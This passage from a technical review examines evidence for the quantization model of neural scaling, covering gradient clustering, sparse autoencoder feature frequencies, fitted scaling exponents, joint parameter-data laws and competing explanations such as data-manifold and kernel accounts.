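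The figure of 22 out of 26 is weaker evidence than it looks because the standard for a simple description was low. A cluster qualified if one or two parts of speech accounted for 70 percent of the cluster at the predicted token or at any of the three tokens before it. The training run also used only about 115 million tokens, roughly 1/2,600 of the number the Pythia models were trained on.

A sudden change in one direction isn't necessarily a quantum. If movement in one direction abruptly lowers a token's loss by 1 bit while movement in another raises it by 1 bit, both projected losses jump but the model predicts the token no better. Under the theory, drops in the actual loss must add up to the difference in loss between smaller and larger models. Kangaslahti and colleagues studied changes within single training runs of small models, so their results make hidden steps in polygenic tokens more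 plausible but don't show that such steps explain the Pythia curves.

### Extracting quanta from a training run

In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues tried to extract a list of quanta from a network's training history. They trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. The training set had only 300 numbers, each one to six digits long.

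For each interval between snapshots, they estimated how much each layer's update helped each prediction. They then approximated these estimates with a small number of candidate quanta. Each candidate has a yes-or-no list of the predictions it helps and a curve of how much it helps them over time. They stopped adding candidates when the next one would have explained less than 3 percent of a layer's original variation, which left 13. Three of the 13 had almost all their effect in the first interval, and most of the others took effect in separate periods between about 250 and 1,500 steps, out of 5,000.

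The team used these candidates to build a new model with 35.7 percent of the transformer's parameters. Its top-ranked word matched the transformer's on 84.7 percent of predictions. Candidates that appeared later tended to help fewer predictions, as the theory requires, although the extraction method did not enforce this.

The separate bands in time are a finding, since the method also allowed gradual curves. The method did assume the yes-or-no lists, and this restriction made the fit worse. The candidates explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation, depending on the layer, while the same number of unrestricted components explained 75 to 79 percent. Part of the gap comes from updates that made predictions worse, which the candidates cannot represent and which accounted for about a fifth of the total effect.

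The study's parity experiments also raise the question of whether a task has one correct list of quanta, because the same task can break down into different quanta depending on the training data. In one experiment, a network could learn a composite task either directly or by first learning a simpler task it contains. The networks never learned the composite first when it was 1.1 times as common as the simpler task, but they did in 73 of 96 cases when it was five times as common.

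Another parity experiment compared networks of ten different widths. For alpha values of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.339, the measured parameter exponents were 0.203, 0.259 and 0.320, which are closer to alpha than those in the 2023 parity experiment. The data exponents matched their predictions less well and depended on which part of training the team used for the fit. For the largest alpha, the predicted data exponent was 0.253, but the slope was 0.434 in the earlier half of the chosen stretch and 0.116 in the later half. These exponents describe the average loss, so they don't show whether individual tasks have a sharp threshold in network size.

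Minniti and colleagues did not test their method on ordinary text or on large language models. They say researchers studying less structured tasks would need to check whether the same quanta appear in different training runs.

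## Clustering gradients to find the skills

The theory explains the slope of a loss curve by how often each quantum is used, but nobody had measured those frequencies for language, so they had to be inferred from the loss. For instance, Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequency of the kth most used quantum is proportional to k^−1.083. Frequencies inferred this way can't serve as evidence for the theory, because a different exponent would have led to different frequencies and an equally good fit. Xu and colleagues still assume that the frequencies follow a power law when they derive their joint formula for parameters and data.

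A real test of the quantization model needs a count of the quanta that doesn't use the loss curve. Independent tests are possible for other theories, such as the one in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which predicts the data exponent from two properties of text that researchers can measure directly, without a list of skills. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues tried to count the quanta by sorting a language model's predictions into groups that would ideally depend on one quantum each. The size of a group would then show how often the model uses that quantum.

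### From tokens to clusters

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses the gradient of the loss on each token to group predictions that rely on the same part of the model. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on that token changes as that parameter increases. If the model predicts two tokens with the same mechanism, a change to that mechanism should affect both, and the two gradients should point in similar directions. If the mechanisms are different, the large numbers should be in different places on the two lists.

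The method, which the paper calls quanta discovery from gradients, has four steps:

1. Choose the tokens. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the right token a probability above 90 percent. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it to find.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token. The team left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, since these might reflect which words are involved more than what the model does with them.
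3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs in all, and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1. Gradients that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones have a similarity of 1/2.
4. Group the tokens by spectral clustering. This technique uses the main patterns in the table of similarities (its eigenvectors) to place similar tokens close together as points in a space. It then divides the points into as many groups as the user asks for, which was 400 for the examples in the paper.

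The team also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying, meaning those that completed a three-token sequence that had already appeared. Such tokens were very common, and the method had trouble grouping them in early experiments. Excluding them removes many of the tokens that induction heads help predict, and induction heads are the best-documented candidate for a quantum in language models.

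The size of the gradients limited the choice of model. Even the smallest Pythia model has 19 million parameters, not counting its embedding and unembedding matrices, so 10,000 gradients for those parameters contain about 190 billion numbers.

Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, so the tokens were different numbers but followed the same rule. In another, it predicted the line break in text with a fixed line width. Most clusters contained only one predicted token, such as a comma, though usually the contexts shared a reason for it. Michaud and colleagues also applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

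Other clusters showed no coherent behaviour. Liu and colleagues consider this a practical weakness of the theory, because researchers have to look for the quanta after training and often can't interpret what they find. But an incoherent cluster could be a failure of the method, which puts each token into exactly one cluster even though most tokens are probably polygenic. Michaud and colleagues hoped that tokens with very low loss would be exceptions.

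### The sizes of the clusters

If the clusters correspond to quanta, each cluster's size should reflect how often its quantum is used. Michaud and colleagues ranked the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on log-log axes, where the theory predicts a slope of −1.083. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters, they repeated this for many different numbers and measured the slope of the envelope, the upper edge of all the curves. The slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

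They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the difference of 0.16 is within the margin of error. But that margin is very wide, since slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to values of alpha from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take about five times as many parameters if alpha were 0.44, and about 34 million times as many if it were 0.04.

The figure of 0.2 comes from a simulation in which the team generated artificial gradients for 1,000 subtasks with known frequencies, added random noise, and clustered them. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the curves resembled those from Pythia. The slope of the envelope rose and fell with the true slope but was typically off by about 0.2.

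The method was less accurate when Michaud and colleagues calibrated it on a real network, trained on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks of known frequency. Gradients from the same subtask were clearly more alike, on average, than gradients from different ones. But the method returned a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4, an error of 0.3 even though every input is monogenic and the quanta certainly exist. If the method made the same error on Pythia, the true slope would be about −1.54 and alpha would be 0.54, more than six times the expected value. The error may not carry over from a small parity network to a language model, but nothing suggests that the method is more accurate on language.

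Using the envelope also biases the measured slope towards −1. If the program always divided the 10,000 tokens into equal groups, 100 groups would have 100 tokens each and 1,000 groups would have 10 each. Each curve would be flat, but their upper edge would fall from 100 tokens at rank 100 to 10 tokens at rank 1,000, a slope of exactly −1. The real clusters did vary in size, although some of their curves sagged or dropped off instead of following a clean power law. A slope near −1 is therefore weak evidence that the sizes follow a power law, and the shift from −1.4 to −1.1 in the parity test is in the direction this effect would produce.

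Sample size is another problem. If the model had learned 1,000 quanta with the expected frequencies, the 100th would account for about 12 of the 10,000 tokens and the 1,000th for only one, and no clustering method can recognise a group from a single member. The sample was also far from typical text because it contained only tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly. Such tokens contribute little to the average loss.

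A slope of −2 would have been hard to reconcile with the theory, so the test could have counted against it. The result is compatible with the theory but also with many other distributions, and it can't confirm a value as small as 0.083. Michaud and colleagues call the agreement very rough and the method neither very principled nor scalable. But they did establish that gradients contain enough information to pick out many recognisable behaviours without a person naming them first.

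### Sparse autoencoder features as candidates

Sparse autoencoders avoid the assumption that each token depends on one quantum. As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for using many directions at once. The dictionary entries, called latents, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and researchers then call them features. Several features can be active on the same token, and it is easy to count how often each one is active, even over millions of tokens.

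Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) point out in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that an autoencoder should behave much like a network in the quantization model. If each feature is either present or absent and one latent is enough to reconstruct it, an autoencoder with N latents does best by covering the N most common features. If the kth most common feature has frequency proportional to k^−(alpha+1), the autoencoder's loss falls as N^−alpha. This is consistent with an earlier finding that autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

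A feature describes information in the activations and need not lower the prediction loss, so it is not the same as a quantum. One skill may also involve many features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied variants of the 2023 clustering method to the same small Pythia model and traced which features contributed to the predictions in each cluster. In one cluster, the model predicted the next item in a series using general succession features and several narrow induction features, which recognised patterns such as "A3" followed later by "A". This apparently single skill was a mixture of continuing a series and copying. The paper calls evaluating such clusters an important open problem.

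The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger autoencoder often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting. Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature for the names of months, active on 1.2 percent of tokens. If a larger one has a separate feature for each month, those twelve features have an average frequency of 0.1 percent. Both the number of features and the slope of their frequencies can therefore change even though the language model is the same. The theory requires a fixed list, and feature splitting makes it unclear which dictionary to take that list from.

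### Counting characters on a curve

Some features are hard to count at all because they describe a quantity that varies continuously. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They note that the same behaviour was one of the 400 clusters in the 2023 work, so it is a good test of what a cluster contains.

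The task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens rather than a visible line of text. In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model has to predict a line break instead. The model must keep track of the current line's length, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

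Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Using a 10-million-feature model related to the sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that track position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for later positions cover wider ranges. In most positions, two of the features are active.

This overlap suggested that the ten features were approximating something continuous. The team averaged the model's activations at each of the 150 possible character counts. The averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. Such a curve is an example of a feature manifold, a shape on which nearby points represent nearby values. The ten features mark positions along the curve, and mixing neighbouring features closely approximates the points between them.

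Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one character count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

The later steps of the computation are geometric too. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is a particular distance away. Several of these heads, each matched to a different distance, together give a precise estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

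The clustering method would count all of this as one quantum. Counting features would give ten for the current position alone, plus others for the line width, the space left and the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found the ten position features in dictionaries of several sizes, so the number isn't arbitrary, but some features split by line width. They consider the discrete features and the continuous curve equally valid descriptions, and find the curve simpler where it is available.

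A continuous representation could also improve gradually. When the team estimated the character count from the activations after the first layer, the typical error was 5 characters. A model would presumably break lines more accurately as this error shrank, with no obvious point at which it acquired the skill. But the study examined one finished model, not how the ability develops with scale. Loss could still drop abruptly despite the continuous representation if, as with induction heads, the parts are of little use alone.

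Curved features can also distort feature counts. In simple experiments by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, autoencoders trained on points from a circle kept lowering their loss by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc. If this reduces loss more than learning rare features does, a few common curved features can take up most of the latents. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up nearly all the other latents. The effect mostly disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which the researchers consider more realistic. They leave open whether the effect occurs in practice.

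### Feature frequencies and scaling exponents

The same paper reports a test much like the 2023 frequency test, but with features in place of clusters. The team took two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and ranked each one's latents by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope was −0.74 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

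The paper reads these slopes as an alpha of about 0.5 to 0.7. That appears to be a mistake, because its own formula makes the slope −(alpha+1), which gives alphas of −0.26 and −0.43, and the theory requires alpha to be above zero. The team warns that feature splitting along curves and other autoencoder quirks could make latent frequencies differ from the true ones. They also suggest using the published scaling exponents of language models, 0.07 and 0.34, as rough estimates of alpha, but an independent count is supposed to replace inferring alpha from those exponents.

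Peter and Søgaard (2025) measured steeper slopes in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained their own autoencoders on an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and counted how often each latent was active on 100,000 new tokens. They wanted to shrink autoencoders without retraining them, not to test a theory of scaling. The table converts the slopes from all three studies to alpha.

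| Source of the frequencies | Slope | Alpha it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clusters, smallest Pythia model | −1.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Autoencoders of Peter and Søgaard | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |

The last row includes the 0.083 that Pythia's loss curve implies, but it describes only the middle ranks. The rarest latents, which matter most for further scaling, were active much less often than a power law would predict. Two sets of autoencoders for the same family of models also gave slopes that differ by up to 0.6, several times the value of alpha being tested. The slope evidently depends too much on the choice of autoencoder, layer and range of ranks for any of these numbers to measure the quanta. A better test would take the frequencies and the scaling exponent from the same family of models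 and weight each feature by how much it lowers the loss.

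## Measured scaling exponents against the predicted ones

The theory makes one numerical prediction that needs no count of the quanta. In the original derivation, the parameter exponent alpha_N equals alpha and the data exponent alpha_D equals alpha/(alpha+1). Nobody knows alpha for language, but substituting one formula into the other removes it:

alpha_D = alpha_N / (1 + alpha_N)

Any study that measures both exponents on similar models and text can test the theory. The original rule for training steps gives alpha_S the same value as alpha_D.

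Under this formula the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, but the difference is tiny when both are small. An alpha_N of 0.076 gives an alpha_D of 0.071, and measurement error can easily hide a gap of 0.005. An alpha_N of 0.34 gives an alpha_D of 0.25, so the formula is easier to test when the exponents are large.

### Four comparisons

The largest published exponents for language come from two fits to the Chinchilla training runs, the first in the original 2022 paper. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results from a figure in that paper and fitted the same formula again. The published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and the published error margins were implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The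 new fit barely changed the parameter exponent but raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37.

| Source | Measured alpha_N | Predicted data or step exponent | Measured data or step exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, over training steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

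Only the published Chinchilla fit comes close, and the refit replaces it. According to the refit, ten times as much data cuts the data-limited part of the loss by 57 percent, while the theory predicts 45 percent. The data exponent is also larger than the parameter exponent in the refit and in Kaplan and colleagues' results, which the theory doesn't allow for any value of alpha. The Pythia exponents are too small instead, so no single correction would repair all the mismatches. (The Domino model's step exponent, which equals alpha, would be 0.083 for Pythia and fit slightly worse.)

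In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared the theory's predictions with exponents surveyed from many studies. Most results from one early study had a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as the theory predicts. The published Chinchilla values were slightly closer to the prediction than to the simpler rule that the two exponents are equal. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too messy to support or contradict the theory. The 2024 Chinchilla refit is closer to the equal-exponent rule.

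The exponents also determine how to divide a computing budget C between parameters and data. If the predicted relation between them holds, the best number of parameters grows as C^(1/(2 + alpha_N)), or C^0.43 for an alpha_N of 0.34. If the exponents are equal, it grows as C^0.5. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, grouped the reconstructed Chinchilla runs by compute, found the best model size in each group, and reported good agreement with C^0.5. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the two predictions differ by a factor of only 1.65 in model size after a thousandfold increase in compute.

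### Why fitted exponents are uncertain

Much of the uncertainty comes from the loss floor. If a model's loss is 3 nats and the floor is 1.7, the excess is 1.3, or 43 percent of the total. On log-log axes, the slope of the total loss at that point is only 43 percent of the slope of the excess loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power laws without a floor, and the Pythia exponents also describe the total loss, so both pairs of exponents are probably too low.

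A correction wouldn't necessarily help the theory. If both of Kaplan and colleagues' exponents were too small by a factor of two, the true values would be 0.152 for parameters and 0.19 for data. The theory would then predict a data exponent of 0.132, which is a larger mismatch than before. The corrected exponents could fit the theory only if the parameter exponent needed a considerably larger correction than the data exponent, which is possible because the two experiments covered different ranges of loss.

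The exponent reported for the Pythia models depends heavily on the method. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of 0.037 to 0.06 over training steps, while Liu and Gore report that an exponent of 1/3 describes the training of Pythia models well. Liu and Gore estimated the loss at which each model would level off and subtracted it, and they replaced the number of steps with the sum of the learning rates over those steps. Training programs usually lower the learning rate during a run, so later steps change the parameters less. Because Liu and Gore fixed the exponent at 1/3, the good fit shows only that this value is consistent with the data. They cite earlier work in which fits with a free exponent also succeeded.

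The quantization model itself gives a reason to subtract a separate final loss for each network. If a network has room for only N/C quanta, its loss levels off once it is full, and the step rule applies only before that point. The smallest Pythia model trained on nearly 16,000 tokens for each parameter outside its vocabulary layers, so it may have spent much of its training close to its limit, which would flatten the slope. The Pythia row is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Liu and Gore's step exponent of 1/3 doesn't match the theory either, because it would require an alpha_N of 0.5, and the Chinchilla fits put alpha_N near 0.35.

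Liu and Gore argue that the parameter and data exponents are both 1/3 in current language models, regardless of how often each skill appears in the text. Their prediction differs from the refitted data exponent by about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the quantization model. But they count both 0.28 and 0.37 as close to 1/3, which isn't a strict test either. If they are right, Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are too low by a factor of about four.

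### When parameters and data are both scarce

The relation between the exponents applies when only one resource is scarce, but usually both are. The original theory assumes that only the scarcer resource matters, so it can't explain why larger networks learn more from the same data.

To compare the alternatives, let x be the excess loss that a network of a given size would have with unlimited data. Let y be the excess loss that a network of unlimited size would have with the given data. There are three common ways to combine them:

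- The maximum rule, which follows from the original theory, makes the excess loss equal to the larger of x and y.
- Chinchilla's formula makes it x + y.
- A formula with an outer exponent makes it (x^(1/alpha) + y^(1/alpha))^alpha.

The table shows each formula's predictions for alpha = 0.4 when data is fixed and the network grows. At this alpha, halving x takes 5.7 times as many parameters.

| x (limit from size) | y (limit from data) | Maximum rule | Sum | Outer exponent |
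|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

When data is scarce, the maximum rule predicts that the larger networks gain nothing, while the sum predicts that they gain exactly as much as they would with unlimited data. The formula with the outer exponent gives a result between the two, so extra parameters still help, but less and less.

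A scaling formula can have an outer exponent without assuming quanta. Kaplan and colleagues already used one in 2020, with alpha_D in place of alpha, because they expected the penalty for limited data to shrink as 1/D when data is plentiful. They fitted the data and parameter exponents as independent values, and the data exponent was again larger.

### A joint law for repeated text

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues tested formulas of this kind on models trained many times over on the same limited text. This setting suits the quantization model because the model's data threshold applies to distinct examples, and repeating the text adds none.

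They trained models with 72 million, 140 million, 257 million, 664 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million distinct tokens from DCLM, a collection of web text. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate, number of passes over the data and strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits memorisation. The chosen runs made 16 to 64 passes and mostly used much stronger weight decay than usual.

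The results count against the maximum rule, since increasing model size never abruptly stopped helping. With 100 million tokens, the loss fell from 3.62 nats for the smallest model to 3.47, 3.42, 3.37 and 3.34 for the larger ones. The largest model had 14 parameters per token, and its loss was still about 0.03 nats lower than that of a model half its size.

The results are also evidence against Chinchilla's additive formula, in which the increase in loss from having less data doesn't depend on the size of the network. Fitted to these runs, the formula predicts that every model's loss is 0.35 nats higher with 100 million tokens than with 400 million. In the runs, the difference grew with model size. The best-fitting formula puts it at about 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

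Xu and colleagues derived their first alternative from the quantization model, in which parameters allow a number of quanta proportional to N and data allows a number proportional to U^(1/(1+alpha)), where U is the number of distinct tokens. Instead of taking the smaller number, they add the reciprocals:

1/n = A/N + B/U^(1/(1+alpha))

If either limit alone would allow 1,000 quanta, the two together allow 500. If one would allow 1,000 and the other 10,000, they allow 909. Since the excess loss is proportional to n^−alpha, it becomes

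L − E = (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+alpha)))^alpha

with the remaining constant absorbed into A and B. This is the outer-exponent formula above, written in terms of N and U. It gives the exponents of the original theory when one resource is unlimited, but the theory doesn't determine what happens in between. Xu and colleagues chose to add the reciprocals because it is convenient for fitting.

Their second alternative, SoftQ, has one more constant, rho, that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other. In terms of x and y, the excess loss is

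(x^(rho/alpha) + y^(rho/alpha))^(alpha/rho)

A rho of 1 gives the quanta law. A very large rho gives the maximum rule, and a rho equal to alpha gives a plain sum, although the data exponent remains tied to the parameter exponent. SoftQ can therefore approximate the maximum rule if that rule fits the data better.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues fitted a formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023). This formula keeps Chinchilla's sum but discounts repeated tokens and surplus parameters. The table lists each formula's typical (root-mean-square) error in nats. For the middle error column, they fitted the formulas without the five runs on 400 million tokens, then predicted those runs. The last column uses results from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim and colleagues, 2026).

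| Formula | Constants fitted | All 20 runs | Predicting the 400-million-token runs | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law has one fewer constant than Chinchilla's formula and about half the error. Chinchilla's errors also vary systematically with model size. Its predictions for 400 million tokens were too low by 0.060 nats for the smallest model and too high by 0.014 nats for the largest, as one would expect if limited data raises loss more for larger models.

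The choice of formula affects estimates of how much a training method helps. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that adds copies of the text with some tokens hidden, and they used the fitted laws to estimate how much extra data it was worth. At 200 million tokens, the estimate was 6 percent more data with Chinchilla's formula, 34 percent with SoftQ and 47 percent with the quanta law.

### What the joint fits say about alpha

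The quanta law and SoftQ both assume the exponent relation, so a good fit for the quanta law doesn't test it. The improvement over Chinchilla's formula and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula may come entirely from the outer exponent, which neither of those has. A fairer test would keep the outer exponent, let the data exponent vary freely, and check whether the fitted value is near alpha/(1+alpha).

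Chinchilla's formula leaves both exponents free, so fitting it to the same runs gives a rough check of the theory. On all 20 runs, the fitted alpha_N was 0.52, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.34. The fitted data exponent was 0.29. Without the 400-million-token runs, the prediction was 0.32 and the fitted value was 0.19. On Kim and colleagues' runs, the prediction was 0.54 and the fitted value was 0.46. The data exponent was below the parameter exponent in every fit, as the theory requires, but removing the 400-million-token runs, a quarter of the total, reduced the fitted data exponent by a third. The formula also fits the runs badly.

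The fitted values of alpha are a more serious problem for the theory. Alpha describes how often each skill is needed to predict text, so it should be the same for any two groups of models trained on the same kind of text. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used text from DCLM, but their fitted values differ.

| Runs fitted | Alpha, quanta law | Floor, quanta law | Alpha, SoftQ | Floor, SoftQ | Rho, SoftQ |
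|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Without 400 million tokens | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Kim and colleagues' | 0.50 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.44 | 1.45 |

If data were unlimited, ten times as many parameters would cut the excess loss by 28 percent with an alpha of 0.14 and by 68 percent with an alpha of 0.5. The two groups used somewhat different architectures and learning-rate schedules, but in the theory such differences should change the number of parameters or examples needed per quantum, not alpha.

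The floors suggest that much of the difference comes from the fits rather than the text. A floor of zero would mean that an ideal model could predict every token of web text with certainty, which is impossible. Chinchilla's formula puts the floor for the same 20 runs at 2.11 nats. Over a short range, a low floor with a small exponent can produce nearly the same curve as a high floor with a large exponent, and the amount of distinct data in these runs varied only by a factor of four. The fits can therefore predict nearby losses very accurately and still give little information about alpha.

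Rho is uncertain too. It was below 1 for one group of runs and above 1 for the other, and it has no clear meaning in terms of quanta. SoftQ's success is good evidence that the shortages of parameters and data interact, but much weaker evidence that the models are learning discrete skills in order of frequency.

Other recent work doesn't settle the question. Xu and colleagues report that Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, independently derived the same exponents for unlimited data and unlimited parameters. Liu and Gore, by contrast, used a plain sum with both exponents fixed at 1/3 and got good fits to the Chinchilla runs and to Farseer, another family of language models. They left out Chinchilla runs with too little training. They expect the sum to hold only for large, well-trained models, where they consider interactions between the terms to be minor.

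The two results can both be right, because they concern different kinds of training. In a single pass over plentiful text, more data also means more training steps. Xu and colleagues let their models take as many steps as were useful and limited only the supply of distinct text. Fitting SoftQ and the sum to the same single-pass runs would show whether the outer exponent is needed there too.

### Position frequencies in board games

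Board games let researchers study frequencies outside language, because they can count exactly how often each position occurs. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, did this for AlphaZero, a method for training a neural network to play a game by having it play against itself. The position frequencies followed Zipf's law because of how games branch. Every game starts from the same position and many share their first few moves, while most later positions occur in very few games.

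The networks reduced their loss on the most frequent positions first, as the quantization model predicts, even though these positions are harder to evaluate than the rarer ones near the end of a game. Frequency therefore seems to have affected the order of learning more than difficulty did, at least in these games.

In some games, however, larger networks did not play better. These games had unusual frequency curves, with positions from the end of the game among the most common. Neumann and Gros found evidence that larger networks concentrated on these positions and got worse at evaluating early ones, which matter more for winning.

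Part of this is compatible with the theory, which concerns average loss, not strength of play. If common positions have little influence on who wins, a network can lower its average loss without playing better. But if a larger network keeps every quantum of a smaller one, as the original theory assumes, it shouldn't get worse at early positions. The position frequencies don't determine alpha, because a single skill, such as spotting a winning move, can apply to many positions.

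## Explanations of the power law that need no discrete skills

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for quanta because several other mechanisms also produce one. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations of how loss falls when only one resource is scarce, but described the causes as poorly understood. More explanations have appeared since. The explanations differ on what sets the exponent, and in most of them a network can improve gradually at everything.

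### Fitting a smooth function with more pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as curve fitting. Suppose a chain of straight segments, with their ends on the curve, is used to approximate y = x² between 0 and 1. With 10 equal segments, the largest gap between the chain and the curve is 0.0025. With 20 segments it is 0.000625, a quarter as large, so the squared error is a sixteenth as large. Halving the segment length has the same effect on any smooth curve.

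A function of two inputs needs flat tiles instead of segments, and halving the width of the tiles takes four times as many. With d inputs it takes 2^d times as many. If a network with N parameters can place about N pieces, their width shrinks as N^(−1/d), and the squared error falls as the fourth power of the width:

excess loss proportional to N^(−4/d)

The parameter exponent alpha_N is therefore 4/d. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because the excess loss grows with the square of the error near the true probabilities. The picture of flat pieces suits networks whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum, since these networks compute functions made of flat pieces.

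Text has far too many dimensions for this to work directly. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network first maps its inputs onto a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions, as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The d in the formula is the dimension of that surface. An exponent of 0.1 corresponds to a d of 40, so halving the width of the pieces takes about a trillion times as many parameters. This would explain why the power law continues over so many orders of magnitude.

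Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' final layer, and the estimates closely matched 4/alpha_N. When the target was the sum of a three-input function and a six-input function, the exponent depended only on the six-input part, as the theory predicts for a network that can fit the two parts separately. Results from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, also fitted the formula.

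Language models did not fit the 4/d prediction. Kaplan and colleagues' measured exponent of 0.076 would require a d of about 53, but the estimate for a small GPT-2 model was above 90, which makes 4/d at most about 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure is easier to fit than a generic one. The newer Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 is much further from the bound, at about eight times its value compared with 1.7 times for 0.076. Estimates of d are also unreliable above about 20, where they usually come out too low, so a more accurate estimate would probably lower the bound further.

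One of the experiments suggests a way to distinguish this account from the quantization model. If the loss is the error raised to the power p instead of the squared error, the smooth-function account predicts an exponent of 2p/d, and Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this on a task with about seven dimensions. In the quantization model, changing the loss function changes how much each missing quantum adds to the loss, but the exponent stays at alpha as long as every missing quantum still adds the same amount. For language, researchers could measure the difference between a model's probabilities and those of a much larger model, raise it to several powers, and see whether the scaling exponent changes.

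### Errors as a sum over modes

Kernel regression leads to a formula much closer to the quantization model. It predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training inputs, using a function called the kernel to measure similarity. Extremely wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) calculates the average learning curves of both from the kernel's eigenvalues.

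A kernel splits the target function into a sum of fixed patterns called modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue, and the kernel method learns modes with large eigenvalues from less data. The total error is the sum of the errors remaining in each mode. If the kth mode contributes an amount proportional to k^−(alpha+1), and the method has learned the first n modes, the remaining error is proportional to n^−alpha. This is the same calculation as for the excess loss after n quanta, with modes in place of skills.

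The learning of each mode is gradual, however. In the standard formula for kernel regression, the share of a mode's error that remains is

(cutoff / (cutoff + eigenvalue))²

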